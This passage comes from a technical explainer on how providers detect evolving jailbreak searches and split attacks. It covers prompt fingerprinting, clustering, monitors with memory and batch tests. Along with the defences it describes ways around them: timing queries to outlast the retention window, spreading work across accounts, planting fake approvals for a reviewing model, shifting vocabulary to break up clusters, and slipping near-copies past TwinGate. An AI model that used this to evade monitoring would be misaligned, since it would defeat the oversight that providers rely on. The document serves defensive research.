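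The similarity also depends on sequence length. For A1 and B3, it is 0.8 with single words but 0.11 with five-word sequences, because the changed word, "sale", appears in four of A1's five sequences. Longer sequences are still useful for real prompts because they rarely match by chance, and real prompts are long enough that some swaps leave most sequences unchanged. Ten scattered swaps in a 300-word prompt change at most 50 of its 296 five-word sequences, so the similarity is at least 0.71.

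### Fingerprints for fast lookup

A busy service can't run these comparisons between every new query and millions of stored ones. Edit distance is especially slow, since comparing two 300-word prompts means filling in a table of 90,000 cells. MinHash makes Jaccard similarity fast to estimate by reducing each prompt to a short list of numbers.

A hash function turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program hashes every word sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest result. For two prompts, the smallest hash over all their sequences is equally likely to come from any of them, and the two minima agree exactly when it comes from a shared one. Barring accidental collisions, therefore,

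$$P\big(\min h(A)=\min h(B)\big)=J(A,B).$$

For A1 and B3 that chance is 0.6. The program repeats this with $k$ different hash functions and takes the share of matching minima as its estimate of $J$. The standard error is $\sqrt{J(1-J)/k}$, or about 0.05 for this pair with 100 functions.

The program can also skip most comparisons. It divides the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and looks up each group in an index, so it only examines stored prompts that match at least one whole group. A pair with similarity $J$ passes that test with probability $1-(1-J^5)^{20}$, which is about 80% for the word swap and under 4% for A2 and its crossover child. With smaller groups, the program would find more crossover children, but also many more unrelated prompts.

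### Embeddings and the nearest-neighbour rule

Embeddings, which some attackers use to score replies, can also compare prompts by meaning. The usual measure of closeness between two of these lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between them, so $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ score $24/25=0.96$. A good embedding model should place the reworded umbrella advertisement close to A1, but it would probably place A8 fairly close too, because both sell umbrellas. An embedding can connect texts that share no words, but it can't easily distinguish a variant from an independent prompt on the same subject.

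The simplest way to turn a measure into a detector is the nearest-neighbour rule. If $H$ is the set of stored prompts and $f$ the embedding model, the service flags a new prompt $x$ when

$$\max_{y\in H}\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big)\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. $H$ can be a library of known jailbreaks or a history of recent queries. Only the history can reveal a search that uses entirely new prompts.

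The rule also works when a prompt changes gradually. The winning umbrella sentence, D3, has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 with its ancestor A1, but each of the three steps between them scores at least 0.6. A monitor that compares each variant with its nearest predecessor can therefore trace D3 back to A1, if the intermediate sentences are still in the store.

Most published tests on text use libraries of known attacks, and their results are mixed. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) stored 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and chose a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. On a test set made up largely of stock jailbreak templates, the method caught 91.9% of the English attacks and 78.5% to 87.7% of the same attacks after machine translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic, where word overlap would find almost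 nothing. It caught only 3.3% to 6.4% of a more varied set of unsafe prompts. Even on test prompts from the same public collection as the library, it caught only 25.6% of the English attacks.

Those figures probably understate how well a prompt history can detect an evolutionary search, since sibling variants should resemble each other more than jailbreaks by different people do. But checking prompts against a history could also raise many false alarms. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), labelling each prompt by its nearest stored example missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have about 31,000 false alarms a day. A classifier trained on embeddings flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts but missed 21.9% of jailbreaks.

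Galinkin and Sablotny also report that straight-line distance between embeddings did much worse than cosine similarity. The two measures always pick the same neighbours when every embedding has length 1, because $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, so their embeddings probably had different lengths. A defender can correct this by rescaling embeddings to length 1 before storing them.

### Comparing the template and the question separately

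When an attacker puts a short question into a long template, comparing whole prompts mostly measures how similar the templates are. If the template has 300 words and the question has 15, two prompts with the same template and entirely different questions share 299 of their 329 distinct pairs of adjacent words, a similarity of 0.91. Two prompts with the same question but unrelated templates share 14 of 614, a similarity of 0.02.

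A search for a better template produces the second case. LLM-Virus, for instance, tests each new template on the same ten questions, so the questions recur word for word while the templates around them change. The first case also needs care, because prompts from a company that pastes customer names and complaints into a standard instruction would score 0.91 too.

Scoring the template and the question separately is more informative than using one combined score. The same question in many templates suggests that someone is looking for a framing that works. One template with many questions could be a finished jailbreak in use or an ordinary application, and the content of the questions helps distinguish the two. When both the template and the question stay almost the same, the user may be retrying, perhaps after an error.

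To separate the parts of a prompt, a provider can start with the system prompt, which arrives in its own field. Within the user's message, the long passages that recur word for word across queries are probably the template, and the rest is probably the question. This is harder when a language model rewrites the whole prompt, because the model may make the question part of the story.

Two of the four embedding models that Galinkin and Sablotny tested accept at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words. If the software cuts off longer texts, a question at the end of a long template has no effect on the embedding.

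### Two designs from image recognition

Stateful defences for image classifiers look for many slightly altered versions of one picture. Chen and colleagues gave each account its own history. They trained a neural network $E$ to turn a picture into 256 numbers, so that a rotated or brightened copy stayed close to the original and different pictures ended up far apart. For each new picture $x$, the detector finds the $k$ nearest earlier ones, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and computes the mean distance

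$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|_2.$$

If this value falls below a threshold, the service can ban the account and clear its history. Chen and colleagues used $k=50$ and set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would raise an alarm.

They tested the design on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. Another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both triggered one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can flag the next one. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence made them harder to carry out, since an attacker who loses an account at each detection would need hundreds of accounts for a single altered picture.

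*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with fingerprints and the separate histories with one shared by all accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then lays the values out in a row, slides a window along them (usually 20 values wide) and hashes the contents at each position. A small picture with 3,072 values yields 3,053 hashes. Blacklight sorts these by size and keeps 50 from one end. This method is closely related to MinHash but needs only one hash function. Blacklight flags a new picture if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any single earlier picture.

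The hash function also takes a secret random value, called a salt. Attackers who know the method but not the salt can't work out which parts of a picture will end up in its fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack before it finished, usually within two to seven queries, although detecting one slow-moving attack took 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

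They also compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, with attackers who carried on after each detection:

| | Design by Chen and colleagues | Blacklight, by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History | One per account | Shared by all accounts |
| Average queries before first detection | 52 to 54 | 2 to 28 |
| Share of attack queries flagged | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% to 100% | 0% |
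| Lookup time | Grows with the history | Nearly constant |

A detector that waits for 50 earlier pictures and then clears its history can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%, so the gap in flagged queries doesn't show that the neural network measured similarity badly. Li and colleagues attribute the clearing to the computation needed to compare each query with a long history. Blacklight looks up hashes in an index instead, and in their tests it took a few milliseconds to check a picture against 100,000 earlier ones. A fingerprint of 50 hashes at 32 bytes each takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need less than 2 gigabytes.

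### What carries over from pixels to text

Blacklight's fingerprints carry over easily to prompts because they were adapted from methods for text. Li and colleagues trace them to tools that find plagiarised code and spam email, but left language models for future work. A provider would hash sequences of words instead of pixel values, and could keep the secret salt and the shared index unchanged.

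The detection figures for image attacks are less likely to carry over to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak's wording can change completely from one query to the next. An image attack has to end with a picture almost identical to the original, so many of its queries must be similar to each other. There is also no way to remove the difference between "umbrellas on sale" and "brollies are reduced" that is as simple as rounding pixel values to remove tiny changes.

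Legitimate users rarely send nearly identical photographs, but thousands of them may use the same words to ask a chatbot to summarise an email. A similarity threshold that gives few false alarms on photographs could therefore give many on prompts.

Attacks on language models can also be much shorter than image attacks. REPRO uses a median of 24 queries per request. Chen and colleagues' rule requires 50 earlier pictures for comparison, so it would miss at least half of REPRO's searches, however similar the prompts were. Li and colleagues simulated very short image attacks by keeping only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected 91% to 100% of these shortened attacks for three of the five attack methods, but only 48% and 31% for the other two.

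Malware detection is a closer comparison with text, because software features, like words, are either present or absent and can't change by a tiny amount. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) adapted the detector by Chen and colleagues to malware and also tested a simple count of differing features as a stand-in for defences like Blacklight. Depending on the data set, attackers who knew the classifier's training data evaded the adapted detector in 37.5% to 69.9% of cases on average, and the feature count in 43.8% to 71.3%. They usually needed no more than 100 queries. Rashid and Such explain that attackers on malware classifiers often replace whole features, and each replacement affects the classifier more than a small change to a pixel would.

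Rashid and Such's own detector combines several signals and kept evasion to about 20% at most. One signal, which may also be useful for prompts, counts the features that two programs share and ignores how much else differs. It does this because attackers can pad a malicious program with harmless features to make its versions look different, but they have to keep the features that do the damage. The nearest equivalent for prompts would be to compare the harmful request on its own, which is another reason to separate it from the template. This is an analogy that Rashid and Such did not test on text.

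### How long to keep the history

Suppose a service stores queries for 24 hours and flags a prompt if five similar ones are already stored. An attacker who sends one variant every five hours never has more than four earlier variants in the store, so none are flagged. At that pace, a search of 1,000 queries takes about seven months, which may be slow enough to discourage the attacker, but a search of 24 queries takes less than five days.

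If the service keeps queries for 30 days, it flags the same attacker's sixth query, 25 hours after the first. To stay hidden, the attacker now has to leave more than six days between queries, and 24 queries take over four and a half months. More generally, if the service keeps queries for a time $W$ and needs $m$ earlier matches, a hidden search of $Q$ queries takes at least

$$(Q-1)\,\frac{W}{m}.$$

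Li and colleagues tested a similar strategy against Blacklight, which can clear its store every day. The attacker stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets, or about three years. It took this long almost entirely because image attacks need so many queries. At the same rate of about one query a day, an attack that needed only 24 queries would take less than a month.

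A provider can also limit the history to a fixed number of queries and drop the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can then flush an account's history by sending random queries. They estimated that evading a 10,000-query history this way would raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to $1,500. In a shared history, ordinary customers' queries push out the attacker's earlier ones, so the attacker doesn't need to send random queries. Rashid and Such kept the latest 10,000 queries from all users, and a service that receives ten million queries a day would replace all of them in under 90 seconds.

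### One history per account or one for everyone

If each account has its own history and the same five-match rule applies, an attacker with 200 accounts can send five queries from each, 1,000 in total, without waiting or triggering an alarm. A shared history stores all of these queries together. To keep lookups fast, the monitor by Brown and colleagues compares each new query with the centres of groups of related queries instead of with every stored transcript.

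The price of a shared history is more accidental matches. If a harmless query has a probability $p$ of resembling any given stored query, and these chances are independent, it matches at least one of $N$ stored queries with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p$ equal to one in ten million, this is about 10% with a million stored queries and 63% with ten million. Alanova and colleagues measured a similar effect with their library. At a looser threshold than the one described above, using the whole library instead of a quarter of it raised detection of English attacks on one test set from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the false-positive rate among harmless prompts from 63% to 80%. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more real variants, a trade-off that researchers have analysed formally.

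A provider can reduce the problem by requiring several matches before it raises an alarm, or by keeping refused and suspicious queries longer than ordinary ones. The second option also saves space, although space is rarely the main obstacle. Storing a 1,600-byte fingerprint for each of ten million queries a day takes about 480 gigabytes over 30 days.

### Storing fingerprints instead of text

Prompts contain medical questions, legal problems and company secrets, so a month of them in one searchable store would be a serious liability. Chen and colleagues made the same point about pictures and stored only the 256 numbers for each. Salted hashes reveal less because nobody can run the hash function backwards, but somebody who obtains the salt can still hash guesses and look for matches. Hashing longer sequences of words is safer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only 2.5 billion word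 pairs, which a computer can try quickly.

Stored embeddings require more caution because they preserve meaning, which is also what makes them useful. Anyone with the same embedding model can embed guessed texts and compare the results with a stored embedding. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a provider that changes its embedding model needs the original prompts to rebuild the history.

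Blacklight replaces its salt whenever it clears the store, which limits the damage from a leak. But fingerprints made with different salts can't match, so changing the salt daily limits the history to a day. A provider that wants a longer history could keep each salt for a month and, in the last days before a change, fingerprint every query with both the current salt and the next one. Investigators also can't read a query from its fingerprint. One compromise is to delete the text of ordinary queries after a few days, keep their fingerprints for longer, and retain the text only where a match has raised suspicion.

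## Grouping variants into families

A similarity score compares two prompts, but a campaign may contain a thousand. To group them, a provider can link every pair of prompts that are similar enough. Prompts that are linked, directly or through other prompts, form a prompt family, which probably descends from common ancestors. The provider can then check how many accounts contributed to the family and how suspicious its prompts are when considered together.

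### Clustering the umbrella advertisements

The umbrella trader sent the website 20 different advertisements over four generations. Suppose the website keeps them all and links any two whose Jaccard similarity, measured on word pairs, reaches a chosen minimum. Advertisements that are linked, directly or through others, form one cluster. This method is called single-linkage clustering, and its result depends heavily on the minimum.

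| Minimum similarity for a link | Clusters | Advertisements in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 17 |

The trader's records show the true families. A1, A2, A3 and their descendants form one family of fourteen advertisements, because crossover has mixed their lines. A4 has one child, B4, and A5 to A8 have none. A threshold of 0.25 reproduces these families, except that it groups A7 with A8 because most of their wording is the same. At 0.50 the large family splits into six pieces, and at 0.15 it takes in three advertisements that don't belong to it. A real defender has no such records to check a threshold against.

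Single linkage handles gradual change well. It groups D3 and D4, which share no word pair, because a chain of intermediate advertisements connects them. In real traffic, such chains can also join two unrelated groups through a few prompts that happen to lie between them. Complete linkage avoids this by merging two clusters only if their least similar members are close enough. It would never group D3 and D4, so it is likely to split a long campaign into several clusters.

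Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, applied a related method to real jailbreaks. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 131 communities using graph-based community detection, which looks for groups of points with many links to each other and few to the rest. Most of the 803 accounts had shared only one jailbreak, but 28 had worked on theirs for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each.

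They also tested how slightly rewording old jailbreaks affects their success rate. Against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, their most effective prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time. Changing 5% of the words raised this to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. If those changes were single-word replacements, even the 10% versions would keep a word-pair similarity of about 0.67 or more with the originals, enough to link them under any of the three minimums above. However, people had already labelled and published these jailbreaks, so grouping them didn't require separating them from ordinary traffic.

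### Drawing the family tree

A cluster shows which prompts belong together but not which prompt each one came from. To infer this, the website can go through the advertisements in order of arrival and link each one to the most similar earlier one, if their similarity is at least 0.3. The table compares these links with the trader's records for the twelve children. Its last column lists a second link, explained below.

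| Child | True parents | Most similar predecessor | Similarity | Second link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | A3 and A2 | A3 | 0.33 | A2 |
| B2 | A2 and A3 | A2 | 0.33 | A3 |
| B3 | A1 | A1 | 0.60 | none |
| B4 | A4 | A4 | 0.50 | none |
| C1 | B3 and B1 | A2 | 0.50 | B3 |
| C2 | B1 and B3 | A3 | 0.36 | B3 |
| C3 | B3 | B3 | 0.78 | none |
| C4 | B1 | B1 | 0.80 | none |
| D1 | C4 and C3 | C2 | 0.78 | C4 |
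| D2 | C3 and C4 | C1 | 0.80 | C3 |
| D3 | C3 | C3 | 0.60 | none |
| D4 | C4 | C4 | 0.64 | none |

All six mutation children link to their true parent. Of the six crossover children, only B1 and B2 link to a parent, and each links to just one of its two parents. C1 and C2 link to a grandparent. D1 and D2 link to advertisements that aren't their ancestors. D1, for instance, links to C2, which had already combined earlier versions of the same two halves and so resembles D1 more than either of D1's parents does.

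A tree can't represent crossover, because a crossover child has two parents and each item in a tree has at most one. If each advertisement links to only one predecessor, the family of 14 splits into three trees that start from A1, A2 and A3. The website therefore allows a second link. After finding a child's most similar predecessor, it takes the word pairs missing from that predecessor and links the child to the earlier advertisement that contains the most of them, choosing the later one if two are tied. Every crossover child is then linked to at least one of its true parents, and the three trees join into a single network. The mutation children get no second link, because their missing word pairs don't appear in any earlier advertisement.

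The separation will be less clean with real prompts, because they all contain common word pairs such as "of the". A second link should therefore count only if it accounts for a large share of the prompt, preferably in longer word sequences. Even then, the network is only an estimate of which prompts descend from which, and family membership is more reliable than exact lineage. If the website had lost B3 and C3 from its history, D3 would have no surviving parent or grandparent close enough to link to, but it would still join the family through D2, with a similarity of 0.31.

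### Clustering live traffic

Reclustering all $N$ stored conversations for every new request would be far too slow, because the work grows with $N^2$. Even finding the nearest ones takes $N$ comparisons. Brown and colleagues instead use online clustering, which keeps a summary of each cluster and updates it as traffic arrives. If a million conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, a new request needs 5,000 comparisons.

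Their monitor begins with an ordinary safety check, in which a language model reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The monitor then compares the conversation's embedding $e$ with the centre $c_j$ of every cluster and picks the best match,

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\; e\cdot c_j.$$

If the best match falls below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the nearest cluster, and its centre shifts to account for the new conversation. This lets the centre follow a campaign as its prompts change.

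Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact duplicates. Write the scores in descending order as $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ The monitor asks for a closer look at the cluster when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}>\theta\quad\text{and}\quad s_{(k)}>\sigma,$$

that is, when the $k$ highest scores add up to enough and each of them is high enough by itself. For illustration, take $k=4$, $\theta=2$ and $\sigma=0.4$. Four conversations that score 0.55 each trigger the review, although none of them would justify a refusal. One conversation at 0.95 and three at 0.2 do not. A single request can also trigger a review if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

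Removing duplicates should help especially with evolutionary attacks. A search that keeps changing its prompts adds a new entry to the list with almost every query, while a program that sends one borderline message a thousand times adds only one.

A second language model then reviews a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious conversations, each with a session identifier, and decides whether to allow the current request. It is instructed to give more weight to similar suspicious steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session. It should also ignore any instructions inside the conversations it reviews, and not refuse a request merely because the conversation mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions. Few requests reach this review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

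Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 hacking tasks that an attacking model had split into harmless-looking parts. They mixed the attack conversations into ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic and repeated the test five times with fresh background traffic. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of the campaign's harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

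| Benign conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Campaign recall | False-positive rate per benign conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |

Memory helps by 6 to 12 percentage points in the first setting and about 11 in the second. The monitor without memory does much better here than one might expect from the 20% detection rate in the team's first experiment. One likely reason is that a campaign makes many requests, and refusing any one of them is enough.

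Results from different settings should be compared with some care because their false-positive rates differ. At a looser setting with 100 times as much benign traffic, the monitor with memory caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused something in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many campaigns, the monitor without memory had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations. At the stricter setting in the table, a stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones would have refusals in about 400 of the benign conversations, more than the total number of attack conversations.

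Brown and colleagues also report that memory reduced the number of harmful steps before detection from 37.2 to 25.4 at the slow end of the distribution. But they score a missed campaign at its full length, and the monitor with memory missed fewer campaigns (15.0% against 31.7%), so the drop partly reflects better recall, not only faster detection.

All these figures come from simulated traffic with a deliberately strict policy, under which the monitor should refuse every security-competition task. Brown and colleagues don't claim that a real provider should refuse them all.

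### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. A dashboard showed them the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they could wipe the monitor's memory and start again. This gave them far more access than an outside attacker would normally have.

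The testers settled on four strategies. The first was planting fake approvals in the conversation to mislead the reviewing model. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). The second was splitting a task into steps within one conversation, which the monitor caught in all 29 sessions. The third was splitting tasks across accounts, and the fourth was ordinary jailbreaking, with the attack presented as routine code review or debugging.

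The jailbreaking results are the most relevant to evolving prompts. The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions, because the reviewing model could compare the variants that testers had reused under different user names. The flagging rate was also higher for conversations of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens than for shorter ones, but it did not rise further in longer conversations.

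This is good evidence that jailbreakers leave related variants behind when they work against a defence for weeks. It is weaker evidence about automated searches, because the testers were people choosing what to try next, and Brown and colleagues give no campaign recall for the jailbreaks. People may also reuse variants more than a program written to keep its prompts far apart.

The testers found that changing vocabulary and naming could move parts of one attack into neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster collected enough evidence for a prompt review. They also found that the umbrella family split in much the same way when the minimum similarity was 0.50. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of nearby clusters instead of only one. This might also work for crossover children, which tend to lie between their two parents' families, but the team did not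 test that.

The other weakness produced false alarms, because ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and made later, harmless requests look worse. The repaired monitor removes duplicates, ranks the remaining conversations and passes only the most suspicious to the reviewer. The table shows results from this version. Even so, Brown and colleagues expect a determined attacker who disguises tasks thoroughly, or has a strong jailbreak, to complete part of an attack.

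### Grouping by intent in anonymous traffic

Ordinary embeddings may not be enough to group the parts of a split task, because the parts can be about different things. A request for a script that goes through folders, for example, could be one part of a ransomware project and seem unrelated to the other parts. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group requests by their aim. Their system works without account names, addresses or any other information about who sent a request.

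The training data contain harmful aims that three language models split into harmless-looking requests. For a harmful request $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other requests in the training batch that serve the same aim, and $z_i$ its embedding. Training minimises

$$L_i=\log\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_j/T}\Big)-\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P(i)}\frac{z_i\cdot z_p}{T},$$

where $j$ runs over all the other requests in the batch and $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest texts count. The loss is low when $z_i$ lies close to its partners and far from everything else in the batch. Only harmful requests take the role of $i$. Benign requests appear only in the first term, as texts to stay away from, because pulling them together as well would squeeze unrelated benign topics into tight groups near the harmful ones. The complete harmful request is also part of the training batch, where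 it gives the scattered parts a common point to move towards. Sun and colleagues leave it out of the test.

When a request arrives, a second, unmodified embedding model first checks whether the history already contains an almost identical request. If it does, TwinGate gives the new request the same verdict as the old one, which protects users who send common harmless requests. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if its intent embedding is close enough to that of even one earlier request. Requiring three such matches reduced recall from 77% to 51%.

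On a test set of aims absent from its training data, TwinGate caught at least one part of more than 76% of split tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The second rate looks better than the rates of Brown and colleagues partly because it is measured per request, while theirs are per conversation. If errors are independent, a 0.2% chance of wrongly blocking each request gives a 3.9% chance of at least one wrongful block in a conversation with 20 requests.

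Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attack that splits tasks into parts and adapts to refusals. Its success rate was about 99% with no defence and 9% with TwinGate. It rose to 16% when another model paraphrased every part, and to 18% when the attacker had the detector's weights and optimised against them. These rates were low partly because the attack, like evolutionary attacks, produced many failed attempts, and each one stayed in the history and made the next related request easier to catch.

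TwinGate needs a large labelled dataset and a server with four high-end graphics cards. The dataset contains 8,681 harmful aims and over 250,000 benign tasks split in the same way. A card with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about six million requests and would fill up in less than an hour at the top speed in the tests, over 1,700 requests a second. When space runs out, TwinGate merges similar old entries. It still worked well when the history could hold only a quarter of the traffic.

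Sun and colleagues did not test evolving jailbreaks, for which TwinGate's shortcut for repeated requests could be a problem. If TwinGate allows the first version of a jailbreak, it also allows a near-copy without checking its intent, and it can then do the same for a near-copy of that copy. A search that changes only a few words at a time might therefore get through, unless the provider's other filters stop it.

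The two teams also disagree somewhat about whether ordinary embeddings can group split tasks. Brown and colleagues rely on them, while Sun and colleagues found that an embedding model without the special training did far worse in their system. The difference may be due to the data, since Brown and colleagues embed whole agent conversations, in which separate subtasks may still refer to the same files or target, while Sun and colleagues embed short questions with little context. Variants of an evolving prompt usually share more wording than the parts of a split task in either study.

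### Mining logs for reused templates

*LPDetective*, by Luo, Shen and Wu, looks for a simpler kind of repetition. Automated programs often send a chatbot the same template with different contents, which uses up the provider's computing time. LPDetective groups logged messages by the sender's fingerprint, a summary of features that help identify a user. Within each group, it clusters the messages by complete linkage, using the edit distance between each pair divided by the length of the longer message. It then keeps the text that the messages in a cluster share and replaces the rest with wildcards. The provider can apply the resulting search pattern to new messages almost instantly.

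LPDetective needs past logs and works best with sender fingerprints, but it does not need labelled examples or a language model. Luo and colleagues tested it on 118,000 Bing Copilot messages from one day in March 2024. Bing's existing rules attributed 28.2% of these messages to bots. LPDetective found 93.4% of the bot messages, and 94.6% of the messages it flagged came from bots. The results were similar on two smaller collections of ChatGPT conversations that engineers had labelled by hand.

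Many of these bots were doing ordinary tasks, such as translating sentences or writing product advertisements, so a match suggests automation but is weak evidence of harm. The recommended setting also allows no two messages in a cluster to differ by more than 5% of their length. When Luo and colleagues loosened this limit to 30%, a combined measure of accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.76. The single-word change from A1 to B3 exceeds the 5% limit, at 8%, although in a prompt of several hundred words it would be well under 1%.

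LPDetective is thus better suited to detecting the end of a campaign than the search for templates. The finished templates, which account for most of LLM-Virus's queries, are very close to the patterns LPDetective is built to detect. While the templates are still evolving, each appears with only ten questions before the next generation changes it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on past logs may be slow to detect new patterns.

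### Testing a whole batch at once

Checking a whole batch of prompts against normal traffic requires no grouping. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and a common version compares average similarities. If $X$ is a sample of normal traffic, $Y$ the new batch and $k$ a similarity function, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of different prompts. When both samples come from the same kind of traffic, prompts are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. A batch with many related prompts makes the second term larger than it would normally be. The defender sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of normal traffic with each other, so the test requires no examples of attacks.

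*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies this test to query embeddings to detect people trying to copy a model by collecting its answers. With batches of 1,500 queries, the test falsely flagged 0.3% of the benign ones. It detected every batch in which at least 25% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches in which 10% did, and 59.0% of batches in which 5% (75 queries) did.

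A jailbreak search would usually make up a much smaller share. If an attacker sends 1,000 queries over an hour to a service that receives ten million a day, a batch of 1,500 queries from that hour contains three or four of the attacker's. The test makes more sense for a batch that the provider has narrowed down, such as the traffic from one account, from a set of linked accounts or from users whose prompts the model often refuses.

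*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a more flexible test to jailbreaks. The test uses the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt, so only someone who runs the model can use it. It also needs reference traffic free of attacks. On the llama3-jailbreaks collection, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests, and it indicates which internal features set the batch apart. The jailbreaks fell into two largely unrelated groups, those that wrap a request in other text and those that ask directly. Benign prompts show the same division, so it probably reflects how people build prompts more than whether the prompts are harmful.

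The same approach can compare accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) checks whether the queries from seemingly separate accounts change topic together. This check caught model-copying campaigns in 50% to 96% of test weeks, even though the attackers had padded their traffic. But it detects coordination, not its purpose, so a company that evaluates a model from ten accounts produces the same pattern.

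### Which attacks the evidence covers

| Design | What it needs | What its designers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor by Brown and colleagues | Shared history, suspicion scores, a reviewing model | Hacking tasks split across accounts; also jailbreaks by human testers |
| TwinGate, by Sun and colleagues | Labelled split tasks for training, shared history | Harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions |
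| LPDetective, by Luo and colleagues | Past logs, preferably with sender fingerprints | Bots that reuse a template |
| Test by Liu and colleagues | Sample of normal traffic | Attempts to copy a model |
| *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* | Hidden states, attack-free reference traffic | A collection of jailbreaks |

The campaign recall figures for the monitor by Brown and colleagues, and all the figures for TwinGate, are for tasks split into harmless-looking parts. The evidence on jailbreak variants comes from the two-month exercise, in which people produced the variants, and from the communities that Shen and colleagues found among published prompts. The two-sample test on hidden states also used jailbreaks, but they came from a collection rather than a search in progress. None of these results gives the campaign recall for an attack like LLM-Virus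 hidden in ordinary traffic.

Variants in an evolutionary search usually share wording and often look suspicious individually, while the parts of a split task may do neither. The figures for split tasks are therefore probably a lower limit for searches that change a few words or exchange paragraphs. This is much less certain for a search like EvoJail, which evolves the encoding of a request, because two encodings of the same request may have no words in common and little meaning that an embedding model can detect.

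## Reading speed and progress inside a family

A company that fills in the same template all day also produces a prompt family, but it doesn't create new prompts by varying the ones that get past a safeguard. To tell its traffic from an attack, a defender has to look beyond similarity to when the prompts arrived, how the model answered them, and whether later prompts descend from earlier ones that did well.

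### Estimating the attacker's score

The attacker's program calculates fitness on the attacker's own computer, out of the provider's view, but the provider can estimate it from the prompts and replies, all of which it sees.

Refusals are the easiest evidence to collect. If the model refuses a shrinking share of a family, the search may be working. But a refusal is yes-or-no, so it can't show progress before the first success. The umbrella filter blocked every advertisement in the first two generations, although the trader's best score had already fallen from 1.2 to 1.0. Refusals can also stay common to the end, as they did when LLM-Virus attacked GPT-4o.

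Refusals are hard to recognise automatically. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compared a keyword-based refusal detector with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, on 200 replies. The two agreed on 11.5%, no better than chance. They may partly measure different things, but a keyword list needs checking before a defender relies on it.

A provider that runs its own model could replace the yes-or-no result with the probability that the reply begins with a refusal. Like the score AutoDAN uses, this probability can show progress even while the model still refuses every time.

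A harm classifier can instead score the reply itself, which distinguishes a vague half-answer from detailed instructions. Such classifiers tend to overestimate attack success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful, and found that widely used GPT-4-based judging methods overestimate success by 27% on average. A defender who relies on one may therefore mistake rambling replies for progress in the attack. A classifier can also miss real progress, because an attack like EvoJail may draw out encoded replies that the classifier can't decode.

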